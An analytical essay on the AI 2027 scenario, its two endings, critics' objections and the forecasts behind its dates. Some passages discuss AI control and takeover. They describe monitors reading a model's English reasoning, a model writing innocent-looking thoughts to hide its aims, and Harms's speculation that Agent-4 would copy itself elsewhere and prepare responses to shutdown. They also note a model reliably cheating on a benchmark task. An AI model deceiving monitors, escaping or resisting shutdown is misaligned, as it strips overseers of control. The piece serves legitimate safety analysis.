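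Alexander singled out the choice of whether to use neuralese as the pivotal one in the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he said that neuralese makes AIs more capable but "dooms alignment", because researchers can no longer read a model's thoughts or its messages to other copies. He argued that thousands of copies must communicate to plot together. If they have to write in English, an older model that is too dumb to plot can read everything and raise the alarm, which keeps the stronger models under control long enough to invent better safety methods. He hoped that researchers considering neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. He allowed that the technology behind neuralese might also solve the problem by supplying weak, trustworthy translators for it.

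In his summary, the companies in the branch where humanity survives stick with English, but in the scenario OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027, seven months before the branches split. The committee votes on whether to slow down, and the return to English is one of dozens of research ideas that the enlarged team then considers. So OpenBrain has to give up a technology it already depends on, which is harder than declining to adopt it. At Agent-4's speed, a month of work is worth almost six years of ordinary algorithmic progress, compared with less than two at Safer-1's speed. OpenBrain can accept the slower pace only because the president gives it other companies' computers.

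Readable reasoning isn't enough on its own, since Safer-1 thinks in English and is still misaligned. AI 2027 adds the condition that nobody may train the thoughts to look nice, because a model could then learn to write innocent thoughts while doing something else. OpenBrain also returns to unreadable models within a few months, this time with a trustworthy AI to read them. The plot therefore best fits a slightly different lesson from Alexander's, that companies need readable reasoning while they are still learning how to align an AI. If they give it up before then, they have no trusted model that can read the next one.

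His practical advice holds up, because companies can choose whether to build such models and readers can remember the choice. It is much less clear that neuralese is fatal by itself, because in the race ending OpenBrain also ignores two warnings, turns down a treaty and lets Agent-4 design its successor.

### Why the authors wrote a second ending

The team first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wanted a more hopeful ending that started from nearly the same premises, so they went back to the vote and wrote a new branch, which took several attempts.

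Lifland gave further reasons on the AXRP podcast. The team thought it was worth asking what success would look like and which decisions would make the difference. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to more readers. But offering both endings may lead readers to think the two are about equally likely, which the authors don't believe.

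In the published slowdown ending, two or three months of extra work are enough to align the AI. Lifland said the team also tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer, but they couldn't come up with anything that seemed realistic. A long pause needs either China to pause as well or America to be so far ahead that it doesn't matter, and they didn't find a believable way to get to either from the situation in October 2027. When the interviewer asked whether the good ending needs humanity to be luckier than it should be in several places, Lifland agreed. He thought all the authors would at least accept that OpenBrain can't be confident of success in that ending.

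This failure is weak evidence about the real world because it depends on the scenario's premises, including a very fast intelligence explosion, a Chinese rival two months behind and governments that notice the danger only in the last few weeks. If any of these is wrong, a slowdown could be much easier. The failure does show that, in a world like the one AI 2027 describes, the time to arrange a pause is well before the vote.

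The authors recommend neither ending. They think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they don't endorse many of the later decisions in either branch, and they concede in the PDF that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They call that ending their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, hard work and decent people winning power struggles. They say OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it, and invite both companies to write a ten-page scenario of what they hope will happen instead. In a footnote, they suggest that most people at the leading companies expect something closer to the race ending, except that the AIs turn out to be aligned without any slowdown.

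The race ending makes two separate claims, that misaligned AIs would take control and that they would then kill everyone. Lifland said the team considers the result overdetermined once everybody defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and that the bioweapon is just the mechanism they picked. The plot gives a narrower reason for the killing, which is that people are in the way of the AI's expansion and it places no value on them. An AI that cared about them even slightly could leave them part of the Earth and give up very little, since it is about to settle the solar system. Extinction therefore depends more than takeover on exactly what the AI wants, which the team found the hardest part of the story to predict.

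### Is the good ending too lucky?

Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who found the scenario unrealistically smooth, objected much more strongly to the slowdown ending. In his review he called the race the only realistic ending and wrote that the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He didn't mind the authors writing it as an exercise in hope, but wanted them to label it as one.

Harms's best argument is about Agent-4's behaviour before the vote. AI 2027 asks why Agent-4 would try anything as dramatic as escaping from its datacentre when it can keep quiet and design its own successor. Harms answered that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, which is public, and would know from the slowdown ending that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to copy itself elsewhere as a precaution and to set up systems that act if its owners switch it off. It might also campaign for legal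 personhood, and he thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it.

Waiting is still a reasonable strategy for Agent-4, since weaker models check every line of its code and a failed escape would settle the argument against it. In the race ending, waiting works. But by the weeks between the memo and the vote, the safety team has already caught Agent-4, so it has much less to lose by trying to escape. The slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 not escaping during those weeks, and AI 2027 doesn't give a good reason why it would stay.

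Harms also doubted that people would behave as they do in the story. He expects political leaders to treat a misaligned AI like a difficult employee and ask for better oversight, rather than accept that they need to build a different kind of mind. He expects that if only one country stops, the other will overtake it, and that if both stop, people who want faster progress will move their projects abroad, so only a worldwide ban would work. He also found the calm, fair election of 2028 implausible, and predicted that Donald Trump would try for a third term and split the country.

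He approved of the technical plan, including the return to English and the rule against training the thoughts, but he thought that choosing among models by how safe their thoughts look still pushes the process toward models that look safe. Suppose the team tries 100 training methods, of which five produce an aligned model and 95 don't, and reading a model's thoughts exposes 95% of the misaligned ones. About five misaligned models would pass alongside the five aligned ones, so a model that passes would have only about an even chance of being aligned. OpenBrain can improve these odds by understanding why a method works, as it does in the scenario, but it has only about two months.

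The authors had already conceded much of this. They admit in the PDF that they made optimistic assumptions. Harms guessed that they found the slowdown more realistic than he did, but Lifland's account of the failed drafts suggests that their views were closer to his than he thought. His agreement with them about the race ending is weaker support than it might seem, because he already expected a similar catastrophe and works at an institute where Larsen, one of the authors, used to do research.

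Harms also found part of the race ending odd. Agent-4 solves its own alignment problem by building a successor whose only purpose is to serve and protect it. This resembles corrigibility, an approach to safety in which people build an AI to accept their control and correction instead of trying to give it all their values. He wondered why the human researchers in the story focused on reading the AI's thoughts when they could have taken the same approach as Agent-4.

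### Would defences stand still in the race ending?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the race ending in 2025. He argued that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is now.

The plot supports his argument. New medicines arrive every week in 2028 and doctors can cure most diseases by 2029, yet a year later a dozen engineered germs spread through the major cities and nobody detects them. A civilisation that can fill the plains with solar panels could presumably also put air filters and germ detectors in its buildings. It would also have plenty of time, since Consensus-1 attacks about two and a half years after Agent-5 becomes superintelligent. Alexander estimated that the best open-source models trail the leaders by a year or two, so by 2030 other people's AIs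 should have reached the level Agent-5 was at when it took over, if anybody was still developing them.

The authors could reply that by this point nobody independent is left to build the defences. The superintelligences on both sides have merged into Consensus-1, the treaty requires both countries to use chips that run only Consensus-1, and Consensus-1 is bound to hunt down hidden datacentres that run anything else. The people who would order a network of germ detectors get their advice from the AI that plans to release the germs. Given all this, the attack is plausible, but its plausibility depends mostly on the earlier steps, in which every government and company that matters comes to rely on one or two AIs.

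Buterin's objection applies most strongly to 2028, when Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are still separate and other companies and countries still have capable models of their own. AI 2027 says little about what those companies and countries do. If several independent groups were building defences by then, a single AI would find it much harder to be sure of winning. Since the AI in the story acts only when it is sure, even moderately good defences might delay it for years. But if the leading AI pulls as far ahead in a few months as AI 2027 predicts, its rivals' defences may not help much. The main disagreement here is therefore about the speed of takeoff.

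### "AI 2040: Plan A"

When the authors published *AI 2027*, they promised to set out their policy recommendations later and warned that these would look quite different from either ending. They did so in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario Larsen led. According to Axios, the researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can use the years until 2040 to prepare for it. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

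Each of these measures addresses a weakness of the slowdown ending. The slowdown gains four months, while Plan A aims for more than a decade. OpenBrain keeps its best models secret until a whistleblower intervenes, whereas Plan A would make the companies disclose more from the start. The slowdown protects America's lead by merging the leading companies into one project under a committee of at most twenty people, while Plan A goes in the opposite direction.

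AI 2027 describes what its authors thought would happen, so even its good ending had to follow from decisions they could imagine a frightened government making in late 2027. Plan A describes what governments and companies should do, so its authors can start earlier and assume more cooperation. They no longer face the constraint that their earlier drafts couldn't satisfy, but somebody still has to persuade rival governments to hold back for more than ten years. In 2025 the team couldn't write a believable story in which those governments held back for much longer than a few months.

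## The forecast behind the 2027 date

Both endings of AI 2027 depend on when AI takes over the coding in AI research and on how quickly superintelligence follows. The team published a forecast of each alongside the story. Eli Lifland wrote the timelines forecast with Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard, who was also a part-time intern at METR, and with the company FutureSearch. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the takeoff forecast, which assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long superintelligence would then take to arrive.

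*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. A company with 1,000 engineers would get 30,000 agents, with the raw working capacity of 900,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents only have to build and run experiments, and people can still choose which ones to run. The forecast assumes no pandemic, nuclear war, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption of supply chains.

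AI 2027 estimates the date in two ways. "Time horizon extension" continues METR's trend until it reaches the level of a superhuman coder. "Benchmarks and gaps" starts from the date when AI tops out on a test of research engineering and adds the time needed to get from there to real work inside an AI company.

### Extending METR's trend

Lifland and Jurkovic gave most inputs as a central value and an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the value falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. A simulation draws a value for each input, calculates when the superhuman coder arrives, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

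| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings keep a steady pace, speed up or slow down | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
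| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| R&D progress multiplier once the superhuman coder exists | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |

The 15 minutes is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. METR's horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and on one coding benchmark the doubling time was 2.5 months. The authors chose 4.5 months as a compromise between the long trend, which they noted is the most robust, and the faster recent ones.

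They disagreed most about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought an AI that reliably finished six-month projects could probably automate large coding jobs. But he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work does and because the people METR timed weren't the best in the world and didn't know the codebases. Jurkovic argued that an AI with a one-month horizon might already do much of the work with a little help, since METR's own human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

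Ten years is about 80 times as long as 1.5 months, yet both men's medians fell in 2027, partly because of the shape of the curve.

### The curve that reaches infinity

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, each doubling takes the same time T, and n doublings take nT. In the accelerating version, which the authors call superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fraction a. The doublings then take T, T(1−a), T(1−a)² and so on, and these add up to

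T × (1 − (1−a)^n) / a

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, the total time for n doublings approaches T/a as n grows. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
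|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 256 hours, about Jurkovic's requirement | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years, Lifland's requirement | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds 28 months to Jurkovic's on the steady curve but less than eight on the accelerating one. On the accelerating curve, the timing depends much more on a, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Lifland's ten-year horizon would take 51 months to reach if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each were 15% shorter. Every run of the simulation set a at 0.1. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that this choice was crude and that making each doubling 0.9 times as long as the last had simply seemed "roughly reasonable".

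He also remembered giving 45% to the steady curve, 45% to the accelerating one and 10% to one that slows down. These are the weights he published, and they also appear in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy on the Alignment Forum without the later corrections. He had thought the trend should probably accelerate, but he knew of little evidence for this and many people disagreed, so he gave the steady and accelerating curves equal weight.

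Lifland's main argument for acceleration begins with his view that an AI will eventually be a heavy favourite over the best human at practically any task, however long. It would then succeed more than 80% of the time at every length, so its horizon would be infinite. A steadily doubling number never reaches infinity, so growth has to speed up at some point. Lifland doubts that the horizon would keep doubling steadily and then suddenly jump.

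The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that beats every human. METR's human testers also succeeded less often on longer tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded the point in a footnote, and added that horizons that eventually became enormous wouldn't tell them much about the few years they were forecasting.

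Expecting this to happen eventually also isn't enough reason to expect it in 2027. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and make the curve reach infinity in 2045. Lifland agreed that the forecast depends on people's intuitions and called this unavoidable until researchers find a trend that most of them are willing to extend in the same way.

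The forecasters had two other reasons to expect the doublings to speed up. They thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes few new skills, fewer than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also thought that someone who can plan a long project and notice their own mistakes can probably plan a longer one. But they warned that AI had so far succeeded more through knowledge than through general reasoning, and if each new length requires a lot of training on tasks of that length, the doublings could slow down instead.

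The remaining reason was METR's data, in which the doubling time had halved since 2024. The authors admitted that this trend rested on few data points. In so short a record, a one-off move to a faster steady pace would look the same as continuing acceleration. The forecast also used the recent speed-up twice, to shorten the starting doubling time and to support the accelerating curve. If the speed-up proved temporary, both choices would make the forecast too early.

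### Counting the help AI gives

In the forecast, AI also speeds up its own development. The simulation's R&D progress multiplier starts at 1 and grows exponentially as AI progresses toward a superhuman coder. Lifland expected it to be 8.5 when AI reaches that level, which makes it about 2.9 at the halfway point. Because the multiplier applies only to software, which accounts for half of progress, overall progress at the halfway point is about twice as fast as normal.

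Over the whole distance, this help cuts Lifland's wait by almost half. A rough calculation with his central values, counting from March 2025, gives these dates:

| Curve | Months without AI help, including the 4 for cost and speed | Arrival with AI help, inside the leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 41 | December 2026 |
| Steady | 77 | August 2028 |
| Slowing | 172 | Late 2032 |

His published median of August 2027 lies between the accelerating and steady cases, which he weights equally. Without AI help, the same inputs would put even the accelerating case in mid-2028. The 2027 result therefore depends on both the accelerating curve and the help from AI, which the team later found it had overstated.

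### Starting from a benchmark

Lifland preferred the benchmarks and gaps method because it lists the obstacles between a good test score and real work instead of combining them into one very long required horizon. The method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. The tasks have continuous scores, so an AI can do much better than a typical human. The forecast uses five of the seven tasks. It leaves out one because a model could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

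The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. The forecasters set the target score at 1.5, above about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person could average in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% range for that date ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while the ranges from Lifland and FutureSearch extended to January 2031.

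An AI that does very well on RE-Bench would still be far from replacing an engineering team, so the authors set out a series of milestones for what else it would have to learn. Each milestone includes everything before it. The forecasters estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress, and the simulation then shortened these times to allow for help from AI. The table gives their central estimates.

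| What the AI must do next | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish well-specified projects that take people weeks or a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Manage with a vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the exact work of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
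| Become cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Overcome anything the list left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums of the medians are only a guide. Each estimate has a long tail of possible delays, so the median total time is longer than the sum.

The horizon estimate has some data behind it. Lifland expected an AI that had just topped out on RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. Getting from there to a few weeks takes about five doublings, at roughly three months each. The authors admit that most of their other estimates are much less rigorous. For working without feedback, Lifland multiplied three wide guesses and used the range OpenAI's o3-mini gave for the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed "roughly right".

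Jurkovic's estimate for the same gap has a different problem. He reasoned that removing the feedback would add 12 to 24 months, and that about half of that gap would already have closed by then, leaving 6 to 12 months. He then widened his range at the low end, to between half a month and 18 months. The authors had chosen a distribution whose median is always the geometric mean of its two ends, here 3 months, so his median was at most half of what his argument supports.

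### What each forecaster concluded

The published results give each forecaster's median year for the superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

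The last row gives each forecaster's overall judgement, which includes factors the simulations leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy. Four days after publication, Lifland changed the upper end of his range in that row from 2050 to after 2050. The authors correctly pointed out that 2027 was among the most likely years in every simulation, but in Lifland's version of time horizon extension the single most likely year was 2026, and he gave about a one in ten chance that the superhuman coder would exist by October 2025. Only Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps median fell in the scenario's year, and none of the overall judgements did.

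FutureSearch disagreed most with the story. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its post on the forecast, calls benchmarks and gaps a clever method but gives a median of January 2032. Its forecasters were slightly more optimistic than Lifland about long, well-specified tasks. Almost all the difference comes from messier work, especially work without clear feedback, where they expected closing the gap to take three times as long as he did. They pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score rose, which is impossible on a project without a score.

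This is a good argument, and it isn't specific to 2025. An AI that learns from tasks a computer can mark may improve quickly on METR's scale but much more slowly at work that can't be marked automatically. Lifland had the same worry, and wrote that easy-to-check benchmarks had repeatedly improved faster than he expected while the effect on real work had been smaller. He allowed for this possibility in the long upper tail of his forecast, while FutureSearch put it in the middle of its range.

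Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) gave FutureSearch's other reasons for its later forecast in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. Experiments can take weeks or months to produce a result. The scenario requires a company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own use, but OpenAI had been talking more about consumer revenue. A slower timeline also gives the government more time to step in. These reasons probably explain little of the gap between the forecasts. The simulations leave out government action by assumption, and FutureSearch's median moved only from 2032 to 2033 when it allowed for outside factors.

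Only three professional forecasters produced the overall result, and only two estimated the separate gaps. Their estimates give an outside view of the inputs, but they used the team's structure, so they couldn't test whether it was right. In December 2025 the team replaced this model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did.

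### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits the remaining progress into three steps. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at choosing and running experiments, but works faster and in more copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale of skill, as that person is above the company's median researcher. The third is superintelligence, which has a similar advantage in every kind of cognitive work.

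For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help and without more computing power for training. They then divided that time by the R&D progress multiplier.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
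| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier grows during each step. If it rises exponentially from p to q, a job that would take humans Y years takes Y × (1/p − 1/q) / ln(q/p) years. For the step between the two kinds of AI researcher, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. The step to superintelligence would take humans 95 years but takes about 0.16. Together, the steps fit about 118 years of human research into 13 months. Superintelligence arrives four months earlier in the story than in the median forecast because the team had already fixed the story's dates.

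Alexander gave a shorter version of the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that smarter researchers use the same computers more efficiently, which could help offset the shortage of computing power that sceptics expect to hold AI back. The forecast then depends on how much AI researchers can add.

The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder already allows for serious bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, while experiments would still take time to run. The gain comes from using the computers better, since a company could run its best project on all of its chips for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a result, and stop a failed run early. Their guesses for these effects multiply to 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

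When the authors used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417. This felt too high to them, so they used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. Both depend on small surveys. In one survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies guessed how much faster progress would go with 30 fast copies of every colleague, and their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times. In another, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 when they counted only the skill of choosing experiments. The multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 all draw on those eight answers. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both use the same survey for the value of top researchers, and the authors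 kept them partly because the answer looked reasonable.

Some critics had argued that the parts of research AI can't speed up would limit overall progress. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this assumes AI would run the same experiments as humans. An AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress even if it runs them no faster. This answers the strict version of the objection, but their argument then depends on how far AI can surpass the best humans at choosing experiments. Their evidence is the wide gap between ordinary and excellent researchers, which doesn't show how much better than the best researchers an AI could be.

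The authors estimated how long the later steps would take human researchers alone by assuming diminishing returns. They supposed that ten years of human research would produce an AI as good as a median researcher, and five more would produce one as good as the best, so total effort is multiplied by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large on their scale, so it multiplies effort by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, and takes 19 years. If the earlier gap took ten years instead of five, the next step would take humans 60 years by the same calculation. With AI speeding up the research, it would last almost a year instead of under four months.

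Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over a number researchers often call r, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case, r is about 4. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, had estimated 2 but lowered his estimate to 1.2 by 2025. With r at 1.2, by Kokotajlo and Lifland's arithmetic, human researchers would need about 500 years for the step between the two kinds of AI researcher, and AI would need about eight.

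They prefer a higher value because Davidson mostly measures how much less compute it takes to match an old model, which misses abilities that the old methods couldn't produce with any amount of compute. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, couldn't match a top chess engine even after billions of years of study. The point is plausible and justifies raising the estimate, but nobody has a good way to measure those gains, so it's unclear by how much.

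Even assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the authors' range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Their upper estimate for the last human-only step is a million years, which they concede is probably too high. They left out uncertainty about the multipliers, which would widen the range further, and growth in computing power, which would shorten the wait.

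FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff too. They expected the step to a superhuman AI researcher to take about seven months instead of four, and the next step to take a year. They thought humans alone would need 11.5 years for that next step, which is less than the authors estimated, so they must have expected AI to speed up the work much less.

Lifland told AXRP that the arrival date of the superhuman coder and the length of the takeoff after it are closely linked, so 13 months can't simply be added to FutureSearch's date for the coder. If coding automation arrives early, it will have taken relatively little computing power and research, and the later steps will likely need less too. If the superhuman coder arrived only in 2032, that would suggest progress is harder than the team assumed, and the takeoff would probably be slower.

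## Publication and Alexander's first defence, from April 2025

When AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, Alexander introduced it in an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The scenario was faster than his own forecast. He summarised it in sentences that began with "we think", then asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He gave the team's median dates, which were later than the scenario's, and advised readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

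That phrase is easy to mistake for "80% likely", and people who knew only the title got the year without the percentile.

His summary is blunter than the scenario in places. He wrote that the government would pull AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors, and that AI would automate most of the economy by about 2029. If researchers aligned the AI, power would pass to at most a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials, an outcome he called "technofeudalism", though they would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial. The scenario leaves open how such a group would end up ruling.

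Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed. Lifland said on AXRP the following year that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about.

### The podcast and the question session

On launch day Alexander and Kokotajlo appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which has a large following in the AI industry, in an episode titled *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. It was Alexander's first podcast. In the launch post he jokingly compared his role to that of the concerned Hollywood actor who sits beside the aid expert. He told Patel that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had been almost exactly right, and Kokotajlo replied that he was overselling it.

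Patel's first serious objection was that AI optimists had been wrong before. Some well-informed friends of his had thought coding agents were nearly solved once the early chatbots arrived, but every part of the work had turned out harder than the strongest optimists expected. He said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had taken at least two years after GPT-4 (the gap was about 18 months), and that call centres hadn't yet fired their workers.

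Alexander rejected the premise. He cited Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, in which respondents had predicted that some milestones were five or ten years away, only for language models to reach them within months. He also cited Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the predicted date for AGI was about 2050 in 2020 and had since moved to about 2030.

The surveys are good evidence because the predicted events happened and the experts were wrong about when. The Metaculus figures are much weaker evidence, since AGI hadn't arrived and the changing forecast date shows only that forecasters changed their minds. Patel had also been talking about the most optimistic people, but Alexander responded by citing the average forecaster. AI 2027 is one of the optimistic forecasts, so the record of people with three-year timelines matters more. Kokotajlo came closer to addressing that record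 when he said that plenty of people more bullish than he was had already been proved wrong.

Patel then asked why language models, which have read nearly everything, hadn't made discoveries by connecting facts from different fields. His example was a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and so found a treatment. Alexander replied that people miss such connections too. English speakers, he said, rarely notice that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share an old root meaning luck until someone points it out.

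Patel objected that some people do notice. The archaeologist David Anthony inferred from shared words for "wheel" and "horse" that many Indian and European languages descend from one group of people, about a decade before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander said that Anthony had thought about the problem for years and had good instincts about which ideas to try. He compared this to a chess engine, which can't examine every move and needs rules of thumb to pick promising ones. He thought an AI might do the same if a program made it compare words systematically and note suspicious patterns, but he doubted anyone had tried. Kokotajlo added that companies hadn't trained models to make such connections.

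This explains why the lack of discoveries wasn't damning in 2025. But the takeoff forecast calls an instinct for which ideas to try "research taste", and the scenario needs AI to have more of it than the best human researchers by autumn 2027. Alexander's answer therefore identifies the skill that matters but gives little reason to expect AI to have it on that schedule.

That spring Astral Codex Ten also hosted a question-and-answer session with the whole team. One reader asked what it would take for them to call publicly for a pause, because most people he knew who took the scenario seriously had reacted with despair. A team member answered that they might agree with him, depending on what he meant by a pause, and that one of their next projects would be a set of recommendations for governments and companies, which became Plan A.

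Another reader doubted that Agent-4 would be misaligned. He argued that a model that understands people so well would work out that its makers were trying to reward honesty, not just the appearance of honesty. One reply was that training changes a network mechanically, according to what earns reward, regardless of what the trainers meant. The reader answered that models generalise, so if trainers punish "dogs are blue" and "feathers are heavy", the model may learn to avoid falsehoods in general. The reply was that trainers can reward only what they believe to be true, so their feedback can't distinguish true statements from statements that people think are true.

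That is a good answer to the claim that a clever model would naturally become honest, but it doesn't show which lesson a real model would learn.

### Alexander's takeaways

After the launch, Alexander published a second post on Astral Codex Ten, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about how working on the scenario had changed his views. He said the opinions were his own and that his colleagues might not share them. The post's longest argument is for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself inside a datacentre before it has changed much in the outside world.

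Sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow AI research, and factories and regulations to slow the spread of AI through the economy. If both limits hold, AI gets a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, in a cycle that repeats over decades. Alexander answered the argument about research by repeating the takeoff forecast's point that the same chips can be used better. Since algorithms supply about half of progress, he reckoned that making them improve ten times as fast with a fixed number of chips would make overall progress five times as fast as normal (0.5 × 10).

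The sceptics' next objection is that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. They argue that any AI that uses the chips better than human researchers must already be smarter than them, so the explosion couldn't start before AGI. Alexander accepted that this is partly right, but said there are many small ways to gain speed with the same compute. For example, the same researchers would get more done if they thought faster. He added that AI researchers surveyed by the team mostly expected to go "somewhat faster" with many AI helpers and no extra compute. He argued that these gains would compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year.

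The compounding is the weak step, for the same reason that people argue over r. If AI first made research 1.5 times as fast, and each further gain were 60% as large as the last on a logarithmic scale, the total speedup would level off at 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8. A survey that finds "somewhat faster" can't rule out this kind of levelling off.

If the argument is right, a datacentre full of superintelligences would appear before the rest of the world had changed much. There might not even be impressive products on sale, because companies would rather spend their computing power on research. The slow parts of the economy would then have to deal with superintelligence all at once.

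#### Hacking, open models and a few insiders

Alexander expected hacking to be the first AI ability to alarm governments, ahead of bioweapons, because AI was already improving quickly at code, hacking needs no laboratory or chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thought the alarm would hurt open models and make a pause harder, because no government would want to fall behind a rival's automated hackers. But he thought it might help with biosecurity, since officials would have to build some kind of oversight before AI got good at making bioweapons.

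His reasons for expecting hacking first are persuasive, but it's less clear that oversight of hacking would help with biology. A government that wants the best hacking tools for its own spies may respond by working more closely with the companies and keeping the models secret, which is roughly what happens in the scenario.

He also feared a dangerous period just before superintelligence. If China believed that America would reach superintelligence three months before it did and gain a decisive advantage, it would have to submit or do something drastic, such as strike American datacentres. He thought the same fear could lead to a deal but left readers to judge how likely that was. The danger depends on China's leaders knowing roughly when superintelligence will arrive and what it can do, and they might well be as uncertain about both as everyone else.

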